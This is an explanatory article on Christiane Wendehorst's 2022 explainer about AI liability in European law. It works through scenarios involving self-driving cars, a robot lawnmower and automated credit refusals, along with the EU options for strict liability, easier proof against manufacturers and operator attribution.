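# Christiane Wendehorst's 2022 explainer "AI liability in Europe"

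## What the explainer is and the law it starts from

*AI liability in Europe* (2022), by Christiane Wendehorst, Professor of Civil Law at the University of Vienna, explains how European law dealt with harm caused by AI systems and what she expected the European Union to change. Civil liability law determines when one person has to compensate another for harm. It developed around human conduct, with courts deciding whether a careless person should pay for the harm they caused. This law is harder to apply to AI systems, because they can cause harm when no human was obviously careless.

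The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the effects of data and AI on society, published Wendehorst's explainer for policymakers in the EU, the UK and elsewhere. The institute intended it for people following the AI Act, the EU's general regulation on AI, which was then still a draft. The web edition, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Expert explainer* (2022), is dated 22 September. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had announced two proposals for 28 September: a revised Product Liability Directive, to replace one from 1985, and a new AI Liability Directive. Both came out that day, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons reported in *What is the new EU AI Liability Regime?* (2022). The explainer appeared six days earlier, so Wendehorst could not comment on either text in it. Even so, people soon used the explainer as a guide to the proposals. On 29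 September the trade body techUK (2022) recommended it to its members alongside a summary of the new directive.

Wendehorst sat on the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which advised the European Commission. She co-wrote its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, which influenced most of what followed. According to the University of Vienna's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), she also co-chaired the German government's Data Ethics Commission in 2018 and 2019. By the time of the explainer, she was Scientific Director of the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model laws. In the explainer, she regrets that the European Commission passed over a good solution, which two of her own committees had proposed. Her involvement doesn't make her wrong, but it is relevant when judging her criticism.

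### Four kinds of liability

Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist. If the driver was looking at a phone, the cyclist can sue the driver for negligence. This is fault liability, which requires showing that the defendant acted carelessly or on purpose. If the brakes failed because of a manufacturing defect, the cyclist has a claim against the manufacturer, however careful the manufacturer was. This is product liability. In most EU countries, the van's owner also has to pay for injuries the van causes, even if nobody did anything wrong and the van had no defect. This is strict liability. If the driver was working for a courier firm, the firm may also be liable for the driver's mistake, which is vicarious liability.

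An injured person can often bring several of these claims at once. The European Commission gave the example of a car accident in its February 2020 report on AI, robotics and liability. The victim typically has claims against the owner, the driver and, if the car was defective, the producer. In practice the motor insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from the producer.

The categories are less distinct than the van example suggests. Wendehorst treats strict liability as a spectrum. At the strictest end, the defendant is liable just for having caused the harm, and can usually escape liability only by showing force majeure, an outside event beyond anyone's control. Vicarious liability varies from country to country. Some legal systems, as the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies described, hold an employer liable for whatever an employee does under the employer's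 direction and for its benefit. A German employer can avoid liability in tort (the law of wrongs outside contract) by showing that it chose and supervised the employee with due care. Under Austrian tort law, which is narrower still, the employer is liable only if the employee was unfit for the work or the employer knew the employee was dangerous. A proposal to treat an AI system like an employee would therefore mean different things in different member states.

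Product liability was the main exception to this patchwork, because the 1985 directive had harmonised it across the EU. Most of the rest was national law, so the legal form of any new measure mattered. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive requires each state to pass its own laws to achieve a certain result, but lets it choose how. The cyclist's lawyer could quote the EU text in court if the measure were a regulation, but would normally quote the national statute if it were a directive.

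By September 2022 Wendehorst thought the Commission was settling on a directive rather than a regulation. Her explanation is that national tort regimes differ greatly and their rules interlock. A regulation that overrode them only for harm caused by AI would disrupt all of them, and a person knocked down by a machine would fall under different rules from a person knocked down by a human.

### What an injured person has to prove

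The claimant bears most of the burden of proof. In a fault claim, the injured person has to prove the damage, the defendant's fault and a causal link between the two. In a product claim, they have to prove a defect instead of fault, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may reasonably expect. The standard of proof varies by country. Most civil law systems require something close to certainty, according to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, while common law systems require a probability above 50%. A claimant who cannot prove causation to the required standard gets nothing, even if the defendant was plainly negligent.

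The group illustrates the difficulty with a smoke detector that fails to go off. If the wiring is bad, someone can open the device and see it. If the firmware (the software built into the device) is at fault, an expert has to work through the code and check whether it suits the hardware. If the software has also been learning from outside data since the owner switched it on, even a full reading of the original code may not explain the failure.

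In its 2021 consultation, the Commission said that three properties of AI make proof harder, and Wendehorst starts from them. The first is opacity. It is hard to say why a machine-learning system produced a given output, and the injured person may be unable to examine the system without the cooperation of the company she is suing. The second is complexity, the number of parts and suppliers involved. If an autonomous car runs into a tree, the cause might be its design, bad sensor data, a faulty update from another firm, or an update the owner never installed.

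Autonomy, the system's capacity to act without anyone specifying each step, can mean that there is no human lapse to find, whereas opacity and complexity make evidence expensive to find. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered a developer who used the best knowledge available and lawfully put a system on the market. If that system later makes a harmful decision on its own, the harm may not trace back to any flaw in the original design. It is also far from clear whether releasing the system, or using it in that setting, was itself careless.

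Courts and legislators have ways to ease the victim's burden of proof. Some courts accept prima facie evidence, inferring the cause from what typically happens unless the defendant shows a real possibility of another cause. Some hold missing log files against the party who should have kept them. For certain kinds of case, including medical malpractice in Germany, legislators have shifted the burden of proof onto the defendant. The group concluded that existing national law gave victims "at least basic protection", but warned that it might not compensate them in every case where compensation seemed right. This fairly modest criticism doesn't support the idea that AI had left a legal vacuum.

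### From electronic persons to a draft directive

The EU's work on the question began in February 2017, when the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots that, in Wendehorst's words, "became famous for recommending the attribution of 'electronic personhood'" to the most advanced of them. "Recommending" is a little strong. In the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), electronic personhood is the last of six options that members asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider", after others such as compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Under that option, the most sophisticated robots would, in the long run, become legal persons responsible for repairing the damage they caused. Members also said that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

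The idea still drew heavy criticism. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics wrote to the Commission calling it "nonsensical and non-pragmatic", according to Daily Sabah's *Giving robots legal status breaches human rights, experts warn EU* (2018). The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* explains the critics' worry most clearly, which was that responsibility would move from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. A robot has only the money somebody gives it, so a victim could win the case and still collect little, while the people who built or used the machine escaped liability. Parliament's idea went no further. The expert group, reporting in 2019, saw no need for it because existing people and organisations could be held responsible for any harm a machine did.

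The Commission had set up that group in March 2018 in two parts, one for the Product Liability Directive and one for new technologies. The second part had sixteen members, including Wendehorst, and met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. The members worked through cases that included autonomous cars, smart homes, healthcare software, drones and algorithmic decisions in finance, and made 34 findings on who should bear which losses and who should have to prove what.

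In its own report, which followed in February 2020, the European Commission committed itself to very little. It was "seeking views" on strict liability for riskier AI and on easing the burden of proof. In October 2020, the European Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask for a regulation on claims against the operators of AI systems, roughly those who use a system and control its use (*Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, 2020). This time, members attached a complete draft law.

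A year later, the Commission opened a public consultation, which ran from October 2021 to early January 2022. It had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The EU had started work on liability in 2017 but dealt with it last, and Wendehorst notes that the Commission had postponed it repeatedly.

### Five reasons to act, and whom they serve

Why should the EU legislate on this at all? Wendehorst gives five reasons, and they don't all favour the same people.

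Wendehorst calls under-compensation the main argument. An injured person may recover less, or find recovery harder and costlier, because an AI system caused the harm. Scholars have argued for centuries over who should bear a loss: the person who behaved wrongly, the one who benefited, the one in control, or the one who could have prevented it most cheaply. She doesn't try to settle that debate. She claims only that the spread of AI should not leave injured people worse off than before, which most people could accept whatever their position in the debate. Six days later, the European Commission adopted much the same standard in its *Questions & Answers* (2022) on the AI Liability Directive, promising victims of AI redress on the same terms as victims of any other harm.

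Her argument about enforcing the AI Act also favours injured people, though less directly. The 2021 proposal for the Act was product safety law. It set requirements on matters such as data governance, human oversight and robustness that certain high-risk AI systems had to meet before anyone could sell them. It also placed duties on the companies that supply AI systems and on the businesses and public authorities that use them. But the proposal gave no rights to the people those systems affect. Although a company that broke the rules might have to answer to the authorities, a person it had harmed could not sue under the Act itself. This surprised some observers, because the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, lets individuals claim damages for a breach. Wendehorst hoped that a liability directive might supply some private enforcement, in which injured people help make companies obey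 the law by suing them.

The gap was perhaps narrower than it sounds. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies pointed out that in a number of countries, breaking a statutory duty already makes a fault claim easier to win. Under the Czech civil code, for instance, a court treats someone who causes damage by breaching a legal obligation as negligent. So a breach of the AI Act could have helped some claimants without any new directive, depending on where they lived.

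Wendehorst also gives a softer reason for EU-wide liability rules, which is public trust. She thinks they would have "important symbolic value" and would reassure people whose picture of AI comes largely from science fiction. She offers no evidence that liability rules have this effect, and it isn't obvious that many people know which rules apply to them. If the rules did reassure people, the companies selling AI would benefit at least as much as the public.

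A level playing field plainly benefits business. Wendehorst observes that some of the loudest calls for an EU regime came from people who worried less about victims than about national courts and parliaments creating strict and wildly different rules. Maximum harmonisation, meaning a directive that forbids member states to go further than the EU standard, would help them most. But it can set the interests of businesses against those of victims. If the EU standard were low, companies would get certainty, but a country could not give its injured citizens a stronger claim. Uniformity is also hard to achieve. Drawing on experience with the 1985 directive, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies warned that harmonising only parts of liability law does not reliably lead to the same outcome in different countries.

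The last reason is the "Brussels effect", a term that the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012 for the way EU rules shape law elsewhere. Others are more likely to copy a region that regulates first. This reason concerns the EU's own standing much more than victims or businesses. Wendehorst adds that Brussels is made up of many bodies and individuals "competing for visibility, influence and success".

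Still, she thinks the case for EU action has to be argued. When the Commission drafted the AI Act, it was working in a field without centuries of national law, but the member states already had long-standing and sophisticated rules on liability. She ends the explainer by saying that the less a new regime adds to those rules, and the less it evens out conditions between countries, the more one has to ask whether the EU needs another law at all.

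DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a trade association for technology companies, was blunter. It responded to the proposals by arguing that existing rules could handle AI with minimal changes, and that there were "very few AI lawsuits" under way. The shortage of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could mean that AI was doing little harm or that injured people could not afford to prove their claims. The European Commission had warned in 2020 that the cost of technical experts might put victims off claiming. Wendehorst takes the more useful approach of asking what the victim of a particular accident would recover with and without AI involved.

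## Testing whether AI leaves an injured person worse off

Wendehorst never sets out a formal method, but she treats her three scenarios in much the same way. She describes the harm, then imagines that a human doing the AI system's job had caused the same harm. She goes through the routes to compensation (strict liability and insurance, the defendant's own fault, vicarious liability, and product liability) and asks what the injured person would get by each, once with the human and once with the AI system. If the injured person is worse off when the AI system caused the harm, the law under-compensates.

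The test compares what a person injured by AI can recover with what they could recover if a human had caused the injury. If they would get nothing in the human case, AI has not left them worse off. The result also depends on the country, because the compensation available for injuries caused by humans varies between countries.

### The self-driving car

Self-driving cars are the easy case because most EU countries hold a vehicle's owner strictly liable, no matter who was driving. This liability comes with compulsory insurance, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer. The University of Graz's *Who is liable for AI failures* explains that Austria's statute on road and rail accidents makes the owner liable even when an AI system was steering.

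The UK is one of the few countries where the victim of a road accident has to show that somebody was at fault. Under its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, however, insurers have to cover harm from self-driving vehicles even if the owner did nothing wrong. A British pedestrian may therefore find it easier to get compensation when hit by a self-driving car than by a human driver, because a driver who was careful owes nothing.

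If the victim gets paid either way, the remaining question is whether manufacturers should pay the insurance premiums that owners pay now, if most crashes of fully self-driving cars come from faulty design. That matters a good deal to owners, manufacturers and insurers, but not to the injured pedestrian.

Wendehorst concludes that "no injured party is worse off than before". This is slightly too sweeping, because some countries exclude passengers from strict traffic liability. In 2019, Greece excluded passengers generally, and Poland excluded those riding free as a favour. If a Polish driver giving his friend a free lift hits a wall while texting, she can sue him for negligence. If his self-driving car steers into the wall, he may not have been negligent, and she would have to prove a defect against the manufacturer. Some traffic statutes also excuse the owner when the accident was unavoidable,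 a defence that makes more sense when a human is driving. These gaps are small, and a legislature could close them by amending the traffic statute.

### The lawnmower and the cleaning robot

Few countries have similar rules for garden equipment. In the second scenario, an autonomous lawnmower runs over a child's feet, or a cleaning robot knocks someone down in a public place. Suppose a landscaping firm is mowing a park, and compensation for the child's injury would be €40,000. This figure is invented, as are all the sums and odds in the worked examples below. In one version, a gardener was driving the mower and not looking. In the other, the mower was a robot that the firm had used with reasonable care.

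| Route | Careless gardener | Robot mower |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €0 in most countries | €0 in most countries |
| Claim against whoever was mowing | €40,000, if the gardener can pay | €0, because a robot cannot be liable |
| The firm's own fault | €0, if it chose and supervised the gardener well | €0, if it chose, monitored and updated the robot properly |
| Vicarious liability of the firm | €40,000 in many countries | €0 where courts limit this liability to human helpers |
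| Product liability of the manufacturer | €0, because the mower worked | €40,000, if the child can prove a defect and a causal link |

The child can collect the €40,000 only once, even if several routes are open. Negligence is normally easy to show with the gardener, but with the robot the child's compensation depends on the last row. The exception is if the firm breached a duty of care, for example by using the robot for a job it was not designed for or by skipping a software update. Wendehorst calls a case where the victim can prove neither a breach nor a defect the "textbook situation" for under-compensation.

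The child still has a legal claim to €40,000 from the manufacturer, but is worse off because that claim is less likely to succeed and may cost more to pursue. If the claim against the gardener has a 95% chance of success and needs no expert, it is worth €38,000 on average. If the claim against the manufacturer has a 60% chance and needs a €10,000 software analysis, which the losing side pays for, it is worth on average 60% of €40,000 minus 40% of €10,000, or €20,000. The family might reasonably decide not to sue.

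Wendehorst doubts that a judge would demand that analysis. When a robot suddenly runs someone down, she suggests, the accident is itself evidence of a defect, and European courts already know how to draw such inferences from prima facie evidence. The injured person might only have to show that the robot moved towards them and that they didn't just trip over it. If so, the case would be much like an ordinary accident. In the invented example, a 90% chance of success and a €2,000 expert bill would raise the value of the claim to €35,800, closing most of the gap.

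Wendehorst puts this as a series of questions and cites no judgments, so it is a lawyer's prediction about what courts would do. The prediction seems sensible for a machine that lunges at a bystander, but less convincing if the mower was following its normal path and nobody saw how the child came to be there. Even if a court inferred a defect, the claim could still fail. The 1985 directive covered only defects present when the manufacturer put the product into circulation, so a manufacturer could argue that a later update introduced the fault. In countries that allow the development risk defence, it could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

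One weakness of the comparison with a human is that an easier claim may not bring the child more money. In Germany and Austria, an employer can often avoid tort liability for an employee's mistake, so the child might have a good claim only against the gardener, who may not have €40,000. A manufacturer almost certainly does. A child injured by the robot could therefore end up with more money than one injured by the gardener, despite having a harder case. In France, the robot case may be easier to win. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for Cambridge University Press written mostly in spring 2021, Wendehorst cites Article 1242 of the French civil code as an example of something close to strict liability for all objects, though she adds that such rules are exceptional and that courts often narrow them.

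The number of machines involved is also small. Most AI systems likely to injure people, such as vehicles, aircraft and trains, already come under strict liability in most of the EU. The few exceptions include lawnmowers, cleaning robots and very small drones, and Wendehorst observes in the chapter that small robots hardly ever do serious harm by themselves. When they do, it is usually because someone used them badly. Her example is a retirement home that lets a cleaning robot roam unsupervised while elderly residents are about. A resident who trips over it has an ordinary negligence claim against the home. Accidents that fit the textbook situation, with no careless operator and no provable defect, are probably rare, though that doesn't help the people injured in them.

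### The refusal of credit

In the third scenario, a bank's AI system wrongly rates a business owner as a bad risk, the bank refuses her a loan, and she has to sell the business quickly because she is short of cash. If the business was worth €300,000 and she gets €220,000, she loses €80,000. This is pure economic loss because it does not follow from any physical injury or property damage.

If a clerk had made the mistake, the bank could have been liable to her for the whole €80,000, however well its managers had behaved. Because software made it, she probably gets nothing from the bank. The bank can show that it bought the system from a recognised company and did everything required of a careful user, and courts do not generally extend vicarious liability to technical systems. She gets nothing from the software company, even if she can prove a defect, because product liability normally covers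 only personal injury and property damage. Credit scoring is not subject to strict liability either.

The child had a claim that was hard to prove, but the business owner has no claim at all, and better evidence about the software wouldn't give her one. Wendehorst calls this an "accountability gap" and warns that companies could "hide behind the AI" as long as they had looked after it diligently. She notes that the same thing happens when a system refuses someone credit because of data that closely track ethnicity, whether or not that person loses money.

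The owner's claim to the €80,000 if a human clerk had refused the loan is less certain than the comparison suggests. In the Cambridge chapter, Wendehorst accepts that an operator can be liable for its AI system only where national law or a contract already places a duty on the operator. Banks are generally free to turn customers away, so the owner would have to show that this bank owed her a proper assessment, perhaps because it was already her bank and had promised to apply certain criteria, and that the clerk got it wrong. She would also have to show that the refusal caused the sale, which is difficult if another bank might have lent her the money. If she would have lost against the clerk's employer, the use of AI has not left her worse off. The gap is therefore wider in countries whose law already imposes broader duties on banks.

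### Safety risks and fundamental rights risks

In the same chapter, Wendehorst explains more generally why the law handles the lawnmower better than the bank. She divides the dangers of AI into safety risks and fundamental rights risks. Safety risks are death, personal injury and property damage, and she would add data loss. She argues that if a program wipes a firm's customer records from the cloud, the law should treat it like the destruction of a hard disk. Fundamental rights risks include discrimination, manipulation, exploitation and humiliation, where the harm is mainly non-financial and doesn't come from a physical injury.

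Wendehorst acknowledges that the line between safety risks and fundamental rights risks is blurred. Depression that a doctor can diagnose is a safety risk, while stress short of an illness belongs with fundamental rights. A recruitment system that favours men discriminates against women and also costs them income. Pure economic loss falls somewhere in between. She places it closer to fundamental rights because, outside contract, most legal systems compensate it only if there was an additional element such as fraud or other unlawful conduct.

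Wendehorst considers fundamental rights risks much more specific to AI. A runaway mower injures people in much the same way as any other dangerous machine, whereas a bank that replaces its clerks with software changes how it judges people. But credit agencies were scoring people with statistical formulas long before AI liability became a concern, so some of these risks come from automation in general.

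Fault, product and strict liability all focus on safety. The exception in Wendehorst's scheme is what she calls non-compliance liability, under which whoever breaks a particular rule must pay for the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. Her main European examples are data protection and discrimination law. She leaves both out of the explainer's credit scenario, although they give the business owner a better chance of compensation than the scenario suggests.

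### What data protection law adds

A person can claim damages under Article 82 of the GDPR only if the regulation has been breached. It is harder to say whether a bad credit score involves a breach, and the leading ruling on that came more than a year after the explainer.

A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions. Lenders generally don't have the information needed to explain a score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score itself is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

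Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected hasn't objected. It allows them only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a statute with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Part of the CJEU's reasoning resembles Wendehorst's. The court said that if only the lender's final refusal counted as a decision, dividing the work between two companies would leave a gap in the person's protection.

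The court later addressed some of the secrecy. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, and her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision. Business secrets don't completely block this. The company may have to disclose them to a court or authority, which then weighs the interests on each side, as the Swiss banking law centre CDBF explains. That should help a claimant who suspects a mistake but can't see inside the system.

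German courts have since awarded damages. LG Bamberg (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, held that the agency must compensate a person for merely passing their unlawful automated score to potential business partners, because the person loses control over their personal data. Another Bavarian court, LG Bayreuth, presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a firm that pays for scores relies decisively on them, unless someone proves otherwise. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a man in Bremen won €1,000 because his SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance.

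People have brought similar claims over false or unlawful entries in SCHUFA's files. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in *Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025), set aside a lower court's refusal to award damages for an unlawful negative report and sent the case back. The law firm BRANDI's *Newsletter data protection 09/2025* (2025) describes a ruling in which a failed credit card application helped establish damage to the claimant's economic reputation.

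Not all claimants win. In January 2026, the higher regional court in Bamberg (OLG Bamberg, 2026) announced that it intended to reject an appeal over a SCHUFA credit score because the appeal plainly had no prospect of success. Higher courts in Munich and Hamm made comparable decisions in 2025.

The awards in Bamberg and Bremen were for non-material harm, and the Bremen award was only €1,000, while the business owner lost €80,000. Article 82 of the GDPR covers financial loss too, but she would have to prove that there was a breach, that it caused the refusal, and that the refusal caused the sale. If the bank relied on her explicit consent and let her ask for a human review, the automated decision may have been lawful even though it was wrong. The GDPR requires accurate data, so a score based on somebody else's unpaid bill could well be a breach, but a bad prediction from correct data is a much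 weaker basis for a claim.

The legal form of her business may also prevent her from relying on the GDPR, which protects natural persons, meaning human beings. A sole trader can rely on it, but if the borrower was a company and the bank assessed only the company's accounts, the case may involve no personal data. Wendehorst's example of a customer forced to sell a business could easily be such a case.

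### Discrimination claims

Discrimination law does more for the person the system turned down because of data that track ethnicity. EU directives require member states to provide compensation that is real, effective, proportionate to the damage and a deterrent to others. They also ease the claimant's burden of proof. Once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side has to prove there was none, as Wendehorst explains in the Cambridge chapter. A bank would not meet that burden just by showing that it had carefully chosen a good software supplier.

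The presumption is hard to trigger because a rejected applicant knows only about her own refusal and usually can't see how the system treated everyone else. The right to an explanation may help her, but an explanation of one decision won't necessarily reveal a pattern across thousands. Discrimination law also protects people only on listed grounds, such as sex and ethnic origin. If the system turned the business owner down because it misread her tax return, she has no discrimination claim, however much she lost.

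## Choosing a rule to repair the gap

Wendehorst discusses three options for accidents like the one with the lawnmower. Lawmakers could make the operator pay even if it was careful, make it easier to prove a defect against the manufacturer, or require the operator to prove that it was careful. She finds problems with each, and her preferred rule was not among the Commission's options.

### Strict liability for the operator

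Under strict liability, the child would only have to show that the mower caused the injury. The landscaping firm would owe the €40,000 even if it had monitored the mower perfectly and installed every update. Almost its only defence would be force majeure, such as a lorry crashing into a cleaning robot and pushing it into a bystander. If insurance were compulsory, the child could be compensated even if the firm had no money.

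The most detailed version of this idea is the draft law that the European Parliament attached to its 2020 resolution. It made the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable and required insurance. "Operator" covered the business using the system and any company that continuously supplied its data and technical support, unless that company was already liable as the system's producer. An injured person had 30 years to sue. Once the operator had paid in full, it could try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the system was defective.

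The draft also capped the operator's liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or for "significant immaterial harm" that led to a verifiable economic loss. Everyone hurt in the same accident shared the cap. If a machine injured five people who each lost €600,000, each would get €400,000 and would need another claim, such as one against the manufacturer for a defect, to recover the rest.

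Whether any of this would have helped the child depends on whether a robot mower counts as high-risk, which the draft does not settle. An annex was supposed to list every high-risk system, but members left it blank. For unlisted systems, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault unless it proved that it had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. A careful firm with an unlisted mower would therefore have owed the child nothing. In the resolution itself, members wanted an exception that would impose strict liability for a system the Commission had not yet assessed, once it had caused repeated serious incidents. If the Commission then added the system to the list, the change would apply from the first proven incident, so even the first victim could benefit.

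Wendehorst's main objection concerns this list. Operators need to know in advance whether they are strictly liable. Most dangerous machines are already covered, so she doubts that the few exceptions justify a new regime when lawmakers could extend the existing statutes on vehicles or aircraft.

She also helped write the European Law Institute's answer to the Commission's consultation, which raises a more basic doubt. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues point out in *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation* that strict liability usually applies to things that are dangerous in themselves, and AI often isn't. They think a system would probably not qualify just because the draft AI Act labelled it high-risk. They also ask why someone hit by a self-driving car should find it easier to get compensation than someone hit by an ordinary one.

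The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technology, wanted to go much further. Its *FLI Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022) recommends strict liability for every high-risk system under the AI Act and for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can adapt to many different tasks. If a healthcare chatbot encourages a patient to harm himself, the paper argues, a court may have no idea how much care was appropriate, but under strict liability it wouldn't need to decide.

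Extending the traffic statutes would not help the patient, because a chatbot is neither a vehicle nor an aircraft, so it is a weak reply to say that most dangerous machines are already covered. But the institute's proposal is too broad. The draft AI Act also treated credit scoring as high-risk, and a bank that refuses a loan usually leaves the applicant worse off, even when it was right to refuse. If causing a loss were enough for liability, the bank would have to compensate people who could never have repaid. The law would also have to require some kind of mistake, which brings back much of the difficulty that strict liability was supposed to remove.

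The institute also cites the 2019 expert group in support. But the group's recommendation was narrower, covering technologies that typically cause significant harm "comparable to the risks already subject to strict liability", and many high-risk systems would not meet that test.

### What strict liability does to incentives

Economists judge a liability rule partly by whether it leads people to take the right amount of care, meaning every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, show that strict liability and fault liability do equally well in a simple model. Let *p* be the chance of an accident, *X* the harm it would cause, and *C*(1 − *p*) the cost of keeping the chance down to *p*. Under strict liability, a firm minimises *pX* + *C*(1 − *p*). Under fault liability, it pays only for risk above the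 efficient level *p*\*, so it minimises (*p* − *p*\*)*X* + *C*(1 − *p*). Because *p*\* is a fixed number, the firm chooses the same *p* in both cases.

But the court's job is very different under the two rules. In one of Buiten and colleagues' examples, the efficient chance of failure is 1%, the actual chance was 5%, and the accident caused €1 million of harm. The fault rule in their model awards four-fifths of the harm, or €800,000, and the judge has to estimate both percentages to calculate it. Under strict liability, the award is simply the full €1 million. They therefore prefer strict liability where failures are rare and hurt many people at once.

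Strict liability also affects how much a firm uses a machine. This is useful if the machine is dangerous even when used carefully, but harmful if it is safer than whatever it replaces. A German landscaping firm can often avoid tort liability for a careless gardener. If it were strictly liable for a robot, it would have a reason to keep the gardener even if he injured more people than the robot would. Strict liability might also bankrupt start-ups or prevent them from finding investors. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insured firm has less reason to be careful. But the three authors note that liability can encourage firms to develop safer products, which people are then more willing to use.

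Accidents that two parties have to prevent together are harder still. Suppose, using numbers from Buiten and colleagues, that the chance of a €1 million accident falls from 5% to 3% only if the manufacturer tests the mower and the landscaping firm monitors it. Together, these precautions save €20,000 on average, so they are worthwhile if testing costs €15,000 and monitoring €2,000 (both invented figures). But if the two split any damages equally, the manufacturer saves only €10,000 by testing, so it won't test. Making each of them pay €400,000 after an accident caused by lack of care would correct this, but the judge would again need to know the percentages.

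All this assumes that people can still influence what the machine does. In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) expected that to remain true for the foreseeable future, because AI systems would not be fully autonomous.

The Future of Life Institute cites an earlier report by Buiten, de Streel and Peitz for its point about judges, but in 2022 the three recommended considering strict liability only for particular sectors or applications, which is much closer to Wendehorst's position. They expected a general regime to lead to lawsuits over whether a device was AI and whether it was high-risk. Their recommendation seems right for physical accidents but is less convincing for general-purpose systems, which don't belong to any one sector.

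### Easier proof against the manufacturer

Changing product liability law would help the child sue the manufacturer but would not change the landscaping firm's position. Wendehorst suggests that when an AI product clearly malfunctions, courts should infer that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court could also order the manufacturer to disclose technical specifications and system data. If it refused, the court could assume that the missing information would have damaged the manufacturer's case. The manufacturer could still try to prove another cause or rely on the usual defences, for example that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

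This is close to what she expects judges to do anyway, so it would mainly add certainty, particularly in countries that demand a high standard of proof. It would do little for a child injured by a mower on its normal path, because there might be no clear malfunction. With other kinds of AI, it can be hard to say what counts as a malfunction. As Koch and colleagues remark, everyone knows a lawnmower shouldn't cut off body parts, but it may be less obvious what to expect of an algorithm.

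A rule could go further and make the manufacturer prove that there was no defect, or that the defect didn't cause the injury. Koch and colleagues are wary of reversing the burden on causation because what the victim can't prove may be just as hard for the manufacturer to disprove, in which case whoever bears the burden tends to lose. They would start with log files and a duty to hand them over. Buiten and colleagues would rather lower the standard of proof, and they make the good point that a machine that records its own actions may leave better evidence than an ordinary one.

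The 1985 directive needed revision with or without AI, partly because it was unclear whether it covered standalone software. To cover defects from later updates, Koch and colleagues proposed that a manufacturer who supplies updates should escape liability only by proving that the defect was absent both at release and at the latest update. They also wanted product liability to go on excluding pure economic loss and leave it to national law, so these changes would not help the business owner who was refused a loan.

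### Making the operator prove its care

Lawmakers could instead reverse the burden of proof in the child's claim against the landscaping firm. To avoid liability, the firm would have to prove that it had bought the mower from a reliable supplier and used it for the right job, and that trained staff had monitored and maintained it as instructed. If the firm had skipped an update, it might also have to prove that the update would not have prevented the accident.

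Wendehorst worries that such a rule would be hard on consumers. A neighbour who owned the mower would have to show that he had followed every instruction, installed every update and had the machine serviced regularly. He might well have done all this without keeping records. The European Parliament's draft would have softened the burden by expecting less of consumers than of professionals, and by presuming that anyone who bought a certified system had chosen it carefully.

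Wendehorst is more positive about imposing the rule on businesses. A company with a cleaning robot in a public place would have to document that it had met its duties under the AI Act, or risk losing a lawsuit after an accident. Injured people would in effect help enforce the Act. The rule would matter only for products that are both high-risk under the Act and likely to injure someone, and in 2022 nobody knew how many such products there would be. Lawmakers would not need a separate directive, because they could link the Act's duties to liability in the AI Act itself or in product liability law, as the European Law Institute did in Chapter III of its 2022 draft for a revised Product Liability Directive.

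The institute's consultation response, which Wendehorst co-wrote, is more favorable to presuming a breach of duty than her explainer is. Koch and colleagues think this presumption might "strike the right balance" between no effective liability and too much. They compare AI systems to animals. An owner can't fully control a dog, and it is difficult to prove exactly where its training went wrong, so many countries presume that the owner was careless unless he proves otherwise. They still want courts to use the presumption cautiously, for example where proving carelessness would be disproportionately difficult or expensive.

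"AI liability in Europe" is less enthusiastic about fault-based liability because it focuses on who gets compensated. If the firm was careful and the child can't prove a defect, the child still gets nothing. The bank can still defend itself by showing that it was careful, so the accountability gap stays open.

### Treating the software like a clerk

Wendehorst's solution is the attribution rule, which makes operators liable for an AI system's malfunction as they would be for an employee's mistake. The expert group recommended it in 2019, and so did the German Data Ethics Commission, which she co-chaired. She proposed it again in her response to the European Commission's consultation. In the version that Koch and colleagues endorse, a business that would be liable for a human helper should be liable "to the same extent" when it uses a machine instead.

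Under this rule, the bank could no longer avoid liability by proving its own care. The business owner would still have to prove everything she would have had to prove about a clerk, but if she could have recovered €80,000 for a clerk's mistake, she could recover it for the software's.

Buiten and colleagues also see a case for the comparison with employers. A business that hands a task to someone else exposes other people to a risk and should bear the consequences, although "control" may be harder to define for an unpredictable system than for an employee.

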